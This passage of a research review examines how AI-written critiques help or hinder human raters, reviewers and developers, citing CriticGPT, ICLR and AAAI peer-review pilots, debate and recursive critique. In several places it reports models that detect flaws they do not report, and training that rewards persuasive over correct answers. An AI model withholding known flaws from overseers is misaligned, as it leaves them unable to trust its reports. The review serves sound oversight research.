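A second critic assigned to disagree could also help, even if it is a copy of the first. An ordinary critic has little reason to keep looking for errors once it judges an answer correct, while a debater assigned to the other side must search for evidence against it. The search can still fail if the model cannot tell why the answer is wrong. When people judged Khan and colleagues' debates wrongly, the most common cause was a weak argument from the debater with the right answer, usually because it had chosen poor quotations. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, which found that debate helps only when the debaters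 are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

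## AI critiques in working review systems

Unlike experimenters, who can plant errors or choose questions with known answers, a company checking its training data or a conference choosing papers doesn't know how many errors there are to find. Evidence from these working systems can show how people respond to critiques, but it seldom shows how many more errors people catch with their help.

### Second opinions on "flawless" answers

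McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of the tasks did not involve code, although CriticGPT had been trained mainly on code with planted bugs. They sampled one critique per answer, without the search step. If the critique flagged a possible problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

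The 6% applies to all "flawless" answers, while the 24% applies only to those the critic had flagged, which were probably worse on average. The figures therefore don't show that reading a critique made people four times as likely to find a serious problem. How much the critic added depends on how many answers it flagged. If it flagged a quarter of the "flawless" answers, the confirmed problems would amount to 6% of the total, the same share that second raters found without it, and if it flagged half, they would amount to 12%.

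Before giving a verdict, the people who reviewed the flagged answers had also read a claim that the answer was flawed. A true claim could help them find an error that the first rater had missed, but a false one could lead them to mark down a sound answer. Without a gold label, both cases count as confirmed problems.

A fairer test would give two groups of raters the same flagged answers and show the critiques to only one group. The difference between the groups' ratings would show the effect of reading a critique. If the unaided group also judged some unflagged answers, the experimenters could see how well the critic picks out bad answers.

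The figures are more useful to a company deciding which answers to check again. It would have to review about 17 randomly chosen "flawless" answers to find one that a second rater marks down. If the confirmations are right, it would have to review only about four flagged answers to find one. McAleese and colleagues also found that starting with the critiques their reward model scored highly increased the chance of catching a problem and reduced the rate of spurious flaws.

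### Feedback to reviewers at ICLR 2025

Scientific peer review resembles rating, since reviewers look for flaws and give a score. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference. The AI commented on the reviews, not the papers.

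The system used five copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two read the paper and the review and drafted comments, a third merged the drafts, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty comments, and a fifth formatted the result. The comments dealt with vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks in the review. If the comments passed automatic tests, the reviewer received them about an hour after submitting the review and could revise the review or ignore the comments.

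Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the effect. Of the 22,467 reviews selected for feedback, 3,521 received none, mostly because the system classified them as good enough, while the control group still includes reviews of that kind. If reviewers revised those 3,521 at the control group's rate, about 24% of all selected reviews were revised, and the gap shrinks from 17 points to between 14 and 15.

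| Outcome | Selected for feedback | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth of the review before authors replied | 21 words | 7 words |
| Average length of the authors' reply | 855 words | 807 words |
| Average length of the reviewer's response to it | 116 words | 110 words |
| Share of papers accepted | 32.3% | 30.8% |

The difference in acceptance could be due to chance. In the acceptance row, the first column covers papers with at least one selected review, and the second covers papers with none. ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* explains that the aim was to improve the discussion between authors and reviewers, not to argue for or against papers.

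In one published example, a reviewer had complained that a paper tested its method only on image classification. The AI suggested two questions to ask the authors about other visual tasks, and the reviewer added both word for word. In another, a reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The AI pointed out that the paper seemed to include results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

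Two researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues had chosen these reviews from those whose reviewers adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. The researchers judged whether reviews were clearer, more specific and more useful to authors, so they could have preferred a revision that described a spurious flaw more clearly.

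The AI feedback came closest to correcting reviewers' mistakes when it pointed out that the paper already answered their questions. The system rarely made these comments, because each one required certainty and a quotation of the relevant passage. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI feedback leads reviewers to write more specific reviews, but it provides little evidence about whether they find more errors in papers.

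Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had received the feedback. They welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their judgment of a paper. Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which ChatGPT helped reviewers put their judgments into words but did not reduce their work overall, because they had to check what it wrote. Tufano and colleagues' code reviewers likewise saved no time with automated reviews.

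### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had an AI review the papers themselves. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that all 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review, with no score or recommendation, alongside at least two reviews by people. The AI examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages, and could run code and search the web. It then criticised and revised its own draft. It produced all the reviews in less than a day, at under a dollar per paper.

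Authors and committee members could rate each human or AI review on a questionnaire with a scale from −2 to 2. They rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.61 points higher for raising things they had not considered. But they considered AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues, by 0.38 points, and to contain technical errors, by 0.22 points.

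The 5,834 responses came from people who chose to answer, and different people rated the two kinds of review. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but 29% of those about AI reviews. They also favoured AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, perhaps partly because only the human reviews came with a score. The overall differences therefore depend on who answered as well as on the quality of the reviews.

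Committee members' answers suggest that people and the AI noticed different problems. About 47% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught. While 13.8% said that it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, 55.6% said that it had not. The AI may have misled some of the 13.8% rather than corrected them, and it may have influenced some of the 55.6% without their noticing, for instance by directing them to particular parts of a paper.

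The most common complaint in the written comments was the AI's poor judgment of a paper's novelty and importance, followed by its focus on minor issues. Respondents also said that the reviews were too long and showed a shallow understanding of some fields, and that the AI misread some equations and tables. Readers can miss a serious objection among trivial ones in a long review, and checking an objection based on a misread equation takes time even when they reject it.

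To measure how many errors the AI could catch, Biswas and colleagues used a language model to plant 783 errors in copies of papers accepted the year before. The full system caught 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt asking for a review. It did best on errors of correctness (76.4%) and worst on errors of significance (44.8%). The stage devoted to significance had caught 53.2% of the significance errors, so some were lost when the system compiled the final review. Another model judged whether each review had caught the error. No human reviewers took part, so the test didn't measure how many more errors people would catch with the AI's help.

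Every paper in the pilot received an AI review, so there was no comparison group. In an experiment at another large machine learning conference, ICML 2026, the organizers randomly assigned reviewers to a conservative or a permissive policy on the use of language models. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) could then compare reviews of the same paper under the two policies, using 940 papers with at least one reviewer from each group. But the experiment tests the effect of a policy, and reviewers under the permissive policy did not all have to read the same AI critique, or any at all.

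### Four ratings from one critique

People who read the same critique may reach more similar verdicts. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) gave four researchers a ChatGPT-written critique of a paper rejected from ICLR 2025. The researchers rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, where 5 is just below the threshold for acceptance and 6 is just above it. The four original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

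Wang and colleagues suggest that the detailed critique may have anchored the ratings near the borderline, but there are other explanations. They had picked this paper partly because its reviewers disagreed so much, so four new people would probably have agreed more closely even without a critique. Two of the four also gave ratings without consulting the paper itself, so they had little reason for a strong opinion either way. With only one paper and no group working without a critique, the result is only weak evidence that shared critiques make ratings converge, and it can't show whether the closer agreement was an improvement.

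### Ten developers at WirelessCar

Companies usually review code as pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues check before they become part of the program. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, ten developers at WirelessCar each reviewed two real pull requests. They started one review with an AI assistant's summary and list of possible problems, while in the other the assistant only answered questions. The assistant could search the changes, the rest of the code and the description of the feature that the developers had requested.

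The researchers observed the sessions and interviewed the developers but did not count errors. Several developers said the assistant had found things they might have missed, and one guessed that a team missing ten issues today might miss two with such a tool. The researchers could not check this guess because nobody knew how many issues the two pull requests contained.

Developers also described false or unclear comments, such as a claim that the code lacked an import it already had. Some found it hard to pick out the important findings in a long list. In an earlier interview, one developer warned that people who see too many false alarms stop reading the comments and miss real problems. Reporting flaws that don't exist can therefore lower the hit rate as well as raise the false alarm rate.

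Another developer worried about being "a bit colored" by the assistant's list and missing other problems. Tufano and colleagues had already found in an experiment that reviewers mostly commented on lines that an automated review mentioned, and the WirelessCar researchers designed the question-only version partly to avoid this. The developers especially preferred starting with the AI's review for large or unfamiliar changes, where they would also find it hardest to notice a false comment or an omission.

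As a compromise, one developer suggested getting a summary of the code from the assistant, looking for problems alone, and then asking the assistant whether there are any others. Another thought the tool would be most useful to colleagues who skim a change and approve it. Even a mediocre critique might improve their reviews, but they may also be the least likely to check it.

### Comments that people act on

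A company can easily count how many of a critic's comments its developers act on, because its records show which comments led to a change. The share acted on measures the developers' behaviour, and it is harder to find out how many comments were correct. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5-Codex with GPT-5 is a company's report on its own product, but it did rely on engineers' judgments of the comments.

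The share of AI suggestions that people adopt depends heavily on how much work it takes to act on them. Reviewers at ICLR, who had to rewrite their reviews, adopted 17.7% of the AI's suggestions. This is close to the 16.6% adopted from AI agents' code suggestions in open-source projects. Developers in Tufano and colleagues' study kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised, but keeping them took no extra work. The critics and tasks also differed, but the gap does not mean that GPT-4's comments on code were five times as likely to be correct as the others.

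If a share c of the comments is correct, and developers act on correct comments at rate x and incorrect ones at rate y, then

share acted on = c·x + (1 − c)·y.

Two AI critics can differ widely in accuracy and still have the same acceptance rate, the share of their comments that developers act on. If 90% of a critic's comments are correct, and developers act on 55% of the correct comments and 5% of the incorrect ones, its acceptance rate is 50%. A critic that is right only half the time has the same rate if developers act on 80% of its correct comments and 20% of its incorrect ones. Developers may ignore a correct comment because the problem is trivial or because they plan to fix it later. They may follow an incorrect one because they believe it, or because making a harmless change is quicker than arguing.

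None of these numbers depends on how many bugs the critic missed. If a critic comments only on the ten most obvious bugs in a program, developers may act on all ten comments, whether the program contains 12 bugs or 100. A company can also raise its acceptance figure by making the critic more cautious, as Trębacz and colleagues did when they prioritized precision over the number of bugs caught. That may be the right choice for developers' time, but the higher figure would not mean that fewer bugs get through.

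Bugs that turn up later give only a partial count of what reviewers missed, and they can take months to appear. A method that ecologists use to count animals gives a quicker estimate. Suppose the critic finds 40 genuine bugs, people who have not seen its comments find 30, and 20 bugs are on both lists. The people have found half of the critic's bugs. If they also found half of all the bugs, there are about 60 in total. The two lists together contain 50, so about ten are on neither list.

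This estimate is usually too low, because people and critics tend to find the same easy bugs and miss the same hard ones. It also requires someone to check which reported bugs are real. It fails if people read the critic's comments before reviewing, so a company using it has to have people do some reviews without the critic.

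## Whether the benefit lasts as outputs get harder to judge

People need critiques most for outputs they can't judge on their own, but most experiments have used outputs that a patient person could check. Saunders and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study. They used summaries of short texts, which are not very hard to judge, so the benefit they found from critiques might not carry over to harder work.

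An output can be hard to judge because its error is subtle, as when a path check stops every obvious attack but lets "/safedir_backup" through. It can also be specialised, or long, as when the same check is deep inside a 50,000-line program. Or the model that wrote it may be more able than the rater, who then can't follow its reasoning even with plenty of time. A critic that reads every line can help with a long output, but it may do little for a rater who can't follow the output, because they may not be able to follow the critique either.

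Few experiments have varied difficulty while people had a model's help. In one, reported in *EduPanel*, experts caught small errors less often than large ones. In another, by McAleese and colleagues, critiques did not significantly help contractors on competition programs. Most of the other evidence comes from tests of critic models without human users, or from comparisons between different tasks.

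### Larger models as critics of their own work

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues studied what happens when the models that write and critique answers improve together. They fine-tuned five pretrained models of different ability, each to both write and critique summaries. Contractors then judged whether each model's critiques of its own summaries were helpful.

Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise. Contractors found flaws in more than 85% of the weakest models' summaries but in less than 70% of the strongest models'. Even when contractors had found a flaw, critics had more trouble with the larger models' summaries. But skill at critiquing grew faster with model size than this difficulty did, so larger models could write helpful critiques for a larger share of their own flawed summaries.

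This suggested that critics might keep pace with the models they check, but Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental. The trend was less clear on synthetic tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers, and they did not know whether it would hold if both models were trained with reinforcement learning.

The contractors also decided which summaries were flawed. Since unaided contractors missed most planted errors, the larger models may have made mistakes that neither the contractors nor the critics noticed. The trend for more able models was therefore measured only on errors that people could still recognise.

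### Flaws that a model detects but does not explain

Because a model may recognise flaws that it can't explain, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities: writing good answers, telling good answers from bad ones, and writing critiques that let a person tell. To put them on the same scale, they measured how good an answer each ability can deliver:

- **Writing:** The model writes one answer, and people score it.
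- **Telling:** The model writes two answers and predicts how likely a person is to find a flaw in each. People score the answer with the lower prediction.
- **Critiquing:** The model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person judges whether the critiques are valid and how serious the flaws are. People score the answer that comes off better.

One possible score is how often the chosen answer beats one picked at random from the same two. Choosing at random scores 50%. A perfect chooser scores 75%, because half the time the random pick is the chosen answer itself, and that tie counts as half a win. With N answers instead of two, the maximum is 1 − 1/(2N).

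Suppose answers chosen by the model's predictions win 66% of the time and answers chosen with the help of its critiques win 60%. If the critiques described every flaw the model can detect, a person relying on them should choose about as well as the predictions do. A persistent gap suggests that the critiques leave out some of those flaws. Raters would then approve some answers that the model predicts are bad, and training on their verdicts would reward those answers.

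On summaries, models were better at telling good answers from bad ones than at critiquing them, by about the same margin at every model size. The same was true on logical formulas, but models were better at critiquing on addition and on a school reading test. The gap between the two abilities may have shrunk with size on most of the synthetic tasks, but it grew on the reading test, and the team found no clear sign that larger models were closing it. People chose better answers when they saw eight critiques of each answer instead of one, but their choices still seemed worse than those based on the model's own predictions.

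The gap is an imperfect measure of hidden knowledge. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might predict that a summary is flawed by recognising the writing style of a contractor whose summaries tend to have flaws, without having found any. The comparison also overstates the model's ability to critique, because the model can guess at flaws and leave the person to reject the wrong guesses.

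Critiques may also reveal flaws that a model trained to tell good from bad answers would miss. Suppose nobody knows about a common security hole. A model trained on people's verdicts would learn to approve code that contains it, but a critic might point it out in a way a person could verify.

McAleese and colleagues left the question open in 2024. Their classifiers' scores at recognising tampered code poorly predicted how well critics performed, and they tentatively concluded that training a classifier is not enough to draw out a model's knowledge.

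Newer models, which reason at length before they answer, can also leave out flaws they have found. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) describes a word problem with contradictory figures for how much yarn someone used. DeepSeek-R1 identified the contradiction while reasoning, but picked an interpretation and answered without mentioning the problem. Nobody had asked it for a critique, so it might have reported the contradiction if asked directly for flaws.

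*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into models' reasoning. The models could still reach the right answer, and their internal activity differed measurably between sound and faulty reasoning. But they almost never recovered from errors that arose in their own reasoning. The highest recovery rate was 1.9%, for a small model on school mathematics problems. A model that recovers well from planted errors may therefore be much worse at detecting its own.

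In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests models on reasoning about sound recordings, only two of the critics did better on their own reasoning than on that of other models, and some of the best critics overall did substantially worse on their own. A company that builds its critic from the model it wants to check should therefore test the critic on that model's errors, not just on a general collection of errors.

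### Naming errors in medicine, law and code

Few datasets can show whether a critic has found the real error in specialist work, because experts have to identify each error first. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled such data in *FindTheFlaws*, which covers medicine, science, mathematics, law, programming and Lojban, an invented language. They asked eight models whether each solution was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it. No raters used the models' critiques, so the results show how well the models critique specialised material but not how much their critiques help people.

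| Share of errors correctly named | Best model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 80.4% | 34.4% |
| Contract and evidence law | 81.9% | 58.7% |
| Surgery | 81.9% | 84.6% |
| Lojban | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Arguments about Python programs that reach the wrong verdict | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Arguments about Python programs that reach the right verdict for a wrong reason | 40.1% | 26.4% |

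The table favours the models because it shows the best of the eight for each task. The expert baseline in the first row also comes from a single clinician, whereas several clinicians set the reference answers, and the surgery baseline comes from a majority vote of three clinicians on only 39 flawed sentences. Another model graded whether each description matched the expert's, and it may have been biased towards some ways of describing an error. But newer models have since appeared and may well do better.

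The last two rows come closest to a test of subtle errors, because both cover the same subject. When an argument led to the wrong verdict on a program, the verdict was an obvious sign that the argument contained an error. When the verdict was right, both the best model and the experts named the error only about half as often. Experts also disagreed a lot in these cases, so some of the difficulty may come from ambiguous arguments. Raters who work with a critic face the same task when the critic correctly calls a program faulty but names the wrong flaw.

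Recchia and colleagues also found that, on difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at recognising flawed solutions but worse at saying what the flaw was. The gap between recognising and explaining flaws therefore depends on the model, and a high score for recognising bad answers doesn't guarantee useful critiques.

In the first version of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) explain why harder questions might make this worse. Suppose a model has to predict the next word of a complex document and defend its choice to a judge. Many small patterns in the text may indicate that one word is the most likely, while another word is easier to argue for. Training that rewards convincing arguments would then favour the second word. The same could happen with any task where a model is better at recognising patterns than at explaining its answers.

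### Critiques of critiques

If raters can't judge an output or a critique of it, they might still be able to judge a critique of that critique. In their work on recursive self-critiquing, Wen and colleagues compare this with a manager who reviews subordinates' assessments instead of every detail of the work. They hypothesize that each further level is easier to judge than the one before. In their design, raters compare two answers at the first level, two critiques of those answers at the second, and two critiques of those critiques at the third.

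When people wrote everything, the third level was slightly more accurate than the second. Correct answers rose from 39 to 43 out of 64 in English reading and from 58 to 60 in mathematics. The people who wrote the lower levels were about as able as the judges, so this experiment didn't test oversight of a more able author.

The experiment with AI-written answers and critiques did, and there the third level brought people no overall gain.

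Wen and colleagues ran a test without people that suggests why more levels may not help. They looked at how two models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, responded to different inputs.

| Share of right answers | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, one input right and one wrong | 42.3% | 46.5% | 51.1% |
| Gemma, both inputs wrong | 13.6% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| Qwen, one input right and one wrong | 55.5% | 55.7% | 52.3% |
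| Qwen, both inputs wrong | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

When both inputs were wrong, the models almost never found the right answer. At the higher levels, they saw two wrong answers and two or more wrong critiques, all supporting the same conclusion. A person reading the same material would also see what looks like agreement. Better models than these small, old ones would probably recover more often, but further critiques can't expose an error made at every earlier stage.

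*FindTheFlaws* also gives a reason to doubt that judging a critique is always easier than judging the output itself. Experts scored 0.984 out of 1 when they judged Python programs and 0.890 when they judged arguments about such programs. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the second set contained a larger share of flawed items. But an argument can mislead even a programmer who could have judged the program directly.

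Another approach is to ask for critiques that a weaker judge can check. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires each critique to include a witness, which is evidence such as a counterexample or a failing test. The critique counts as valid only if a verifier can use the witness to confirm it within a fixed budget. For the faulty file check, the path "/safedir_backup/keys.txt" would be a good witness.

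The critic may also object that an answer leaves out steps or definitions, so raters can't verify it in the time they have. Raters could then refuse to approve an answer they can't follow, even if nobody has found an error. This would reject some correct answers, but it would also reward a model in training for showing its work.

### Proofs, papers and agents' plans

People can still correct a capable critic on some specialised work. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge flagged 29 proofs by Anthropic's Opus as wrong. Two people with mathematical training read each proof with the judge's explanation and overturned three of the verdicts. Those three proofs were correct, but the judge had compared them with a longer human proof and treated a case they left out as a gap.

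In this case, people removed about a tenth of the errors reported by the critic. They examined far fewer of the proofs that the judge had not marked wrong, checking a random 18 of the 371 it had classed as taking a different approach from the human proof. Even if all 18 were sound, up to about 15% of the 371 could still contain errors.

AI graders are less reliable on research-level problems. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a procedure for grading proofs and their supporting code. The procedure cut false positives (probably meaning false approvals) by a factor of up to 2.5 for written proofs and 1.5 to 3 for code. Agreement with human graders on code rose from 54.2% to 63.3%, so they still disagreed on more than a third of cases. If the human graders are usually right, people with the expertise to grade research mathematics have a lot to add here.

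Some evidence suggests that critiques make judging research papers feel easier. All four researchers who judged an AI critique for Wang and colleagues found it easier than writing a full review. But the two who never consulted the paper could judge only whether the critique was clear and plausible, not whether it was true.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* gave people a broader set of safety tasks, including plans by AI agents that might do something dangerous. One form of help showed people a model's three best answers in random order, with reasons. In another, the model divided the task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. Both let people see the model's reasoning before they answered, though neither was a critique.

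Groups of three unaided raters recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans. Aided groups recognised 81.2% or 84.9%, depending on the kind of help, but they also raised fewer false alarms on safe plans. The comparison was not a clean randomised test, so the help may not have caused the whole decline. The decline is still consistent with the fact-checking experiments, in which people who saw an assistant's reasoning corrected fewer of its mistakes.

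Bowkis and colleagues expect such corrections to become harder as AI systems do more research. AI errors may not resemble human ones, so a reviewer's experience with colleagues' mistakes may be a poorer guide to where to look.

### When the critic does better alone

A critic may eventually become so good that human checking only makes its work worse. CriticGPT may have been near that point, since contractors who worked with it wrote reviews no more comprehensive than its own, although their reviews contained fewer false claims.

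*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It measured differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| People with AI, compared with | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
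|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, the AI helped people, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. One earlier experiment used the same design for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

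The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and most involved an AI that suggested a decision rather than a critic that listed flaws. Results varied widely. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination, because the better of two measured results is likely to have benefited from chance. Adding the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference, but the type of task did. Combinations did worse on decisions (−0.27) than on tasks where people created something (+0.19, not significantly different from zero). Writing a review is closer to creating something, while giving a verdict is a decision. This might help explain why CriticGPT improved contractors' reviews but an early version did not improve their verdicts.

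If people's accuracy falls more than AI critics' accuracy as outputs get harder to judge, combinations of the two will lose more often. But the AI's lead does not always grow on work that is harder for people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* compared the majority votes of unaided people with GPT-5 mini on several tests.

| Test | People | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda (spotting deception) | 83.3% | 81.7% |
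| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 81.7% | 98.3% |
| QuALITY (long texts) | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| SHADE-Arena (agents that may be deceptive) | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 12.5% | 19.3% |

The AI's lead over people was largest on graduate-level science and smaller on the hardest questions, where both did badly. People did about as well as the AI at spotting deception in Hidden Agenda, but worse in SHADE-Arena.

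How much people have to contribute depends on the accuracy of the critic's verdicts. Suppose that a share c of its verdicts is right, and that a person replaces a share x of the right verdicts with wrong ones and a share y of the wrong verdicts with right ones. Then

accuracy = c(1 − x) + (1 − c)y,

which is higher than the critic's own accuracy only if y/x > c/(1 − c). If the critic is right 65% of the time, the person has to correct its errors at almost twice the rate at which they spoil its right verdicts. If it is right 90% of the time, they need nine times the rate, and if it is right 98% of the time, 49 times.

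In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, the model Sonnet was right on 65.3% of questions. Unaided groups were right on 36.7% of the questions Sonnet got wrong and wrong on about 24% of those it got right, a ratio of about 1.5. When groups were shown Sonnet's three best answers, the figures fell to 20.6% and about 16%, a ratio of about 1.3. The groups' answers would be more accurate than Sonnet's only if this ratio exceeded about 1.9, so using them instead would have lowered accuracy in both cases. Seeing Sonnet's answers lowered the ratio because it reduced the groups' correct answers where Sonnet was wrong proportionally more than their errors where Sonnet was right.

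The case for keeping people is stronger if their judgments can supplement the critic's instead of replacing them. In the same study, people's errors correlated less with a model's (0.41) than two models' errors did with each other (0.60). If someone could always tell which answer to trust, a model and a group of people would together reach 78% to 79% accuracy, compared with 75% for the two models. But the practical methods for choosing between people and a model did slightly worse, on average, than using the better of the two for every question. People's errors also overlapped more with the model's after they had seen its help, which suggests that their independence is easy to lose.

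People can also remove reported flaws that aren't real, as the contractors did with CriticGPT's comments and the mathematicians did with the three proofs. This is worthwhile when false accusations cause serious problems and a person can check them quickly, but it doesn't catch errors the critic misses.

Another reason to keep human raters is that some objections depend on what the rater wants. Saunders and colleagues note that raters with different preferences may never agree that an output has no flaws. A critic could list possible objections and let each rater decide which ones matter. Where preferences differ, scoring higher against one set of reference verdicts doesn't give a critic more authority to decide what counts as a flaw. But people can set a standard without checking every output against it, so this argument supports consulting them about disputed kinds of flaw more than it supports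 having them routinely review outputs.

However, the time people spend confirming a critic's correct verdicts leaves less time for cases where they have knowledge the critic lacks. A reviewer who approves nearly everything may also give a company false confidence that someone has checked the work.

Dividing the work might make better use of people, but the evidence is limited. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. The combinations slightly outperformed the better of the two alone (+0.22), but the difference could be due to chance. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, dividing questions into parts raised people's accuracy by 25 points on long texts and 18 points on Humanity's Last Exam, each measured on no more than 30 questions. It didn't help people detect deception, probably because the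 parts covered what a conversation was about and not whether someone in it was deceiving.

When the verdicts are used to train a model, a human rater who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth paying if they correct errors that the model would otherwise learn to exploit.
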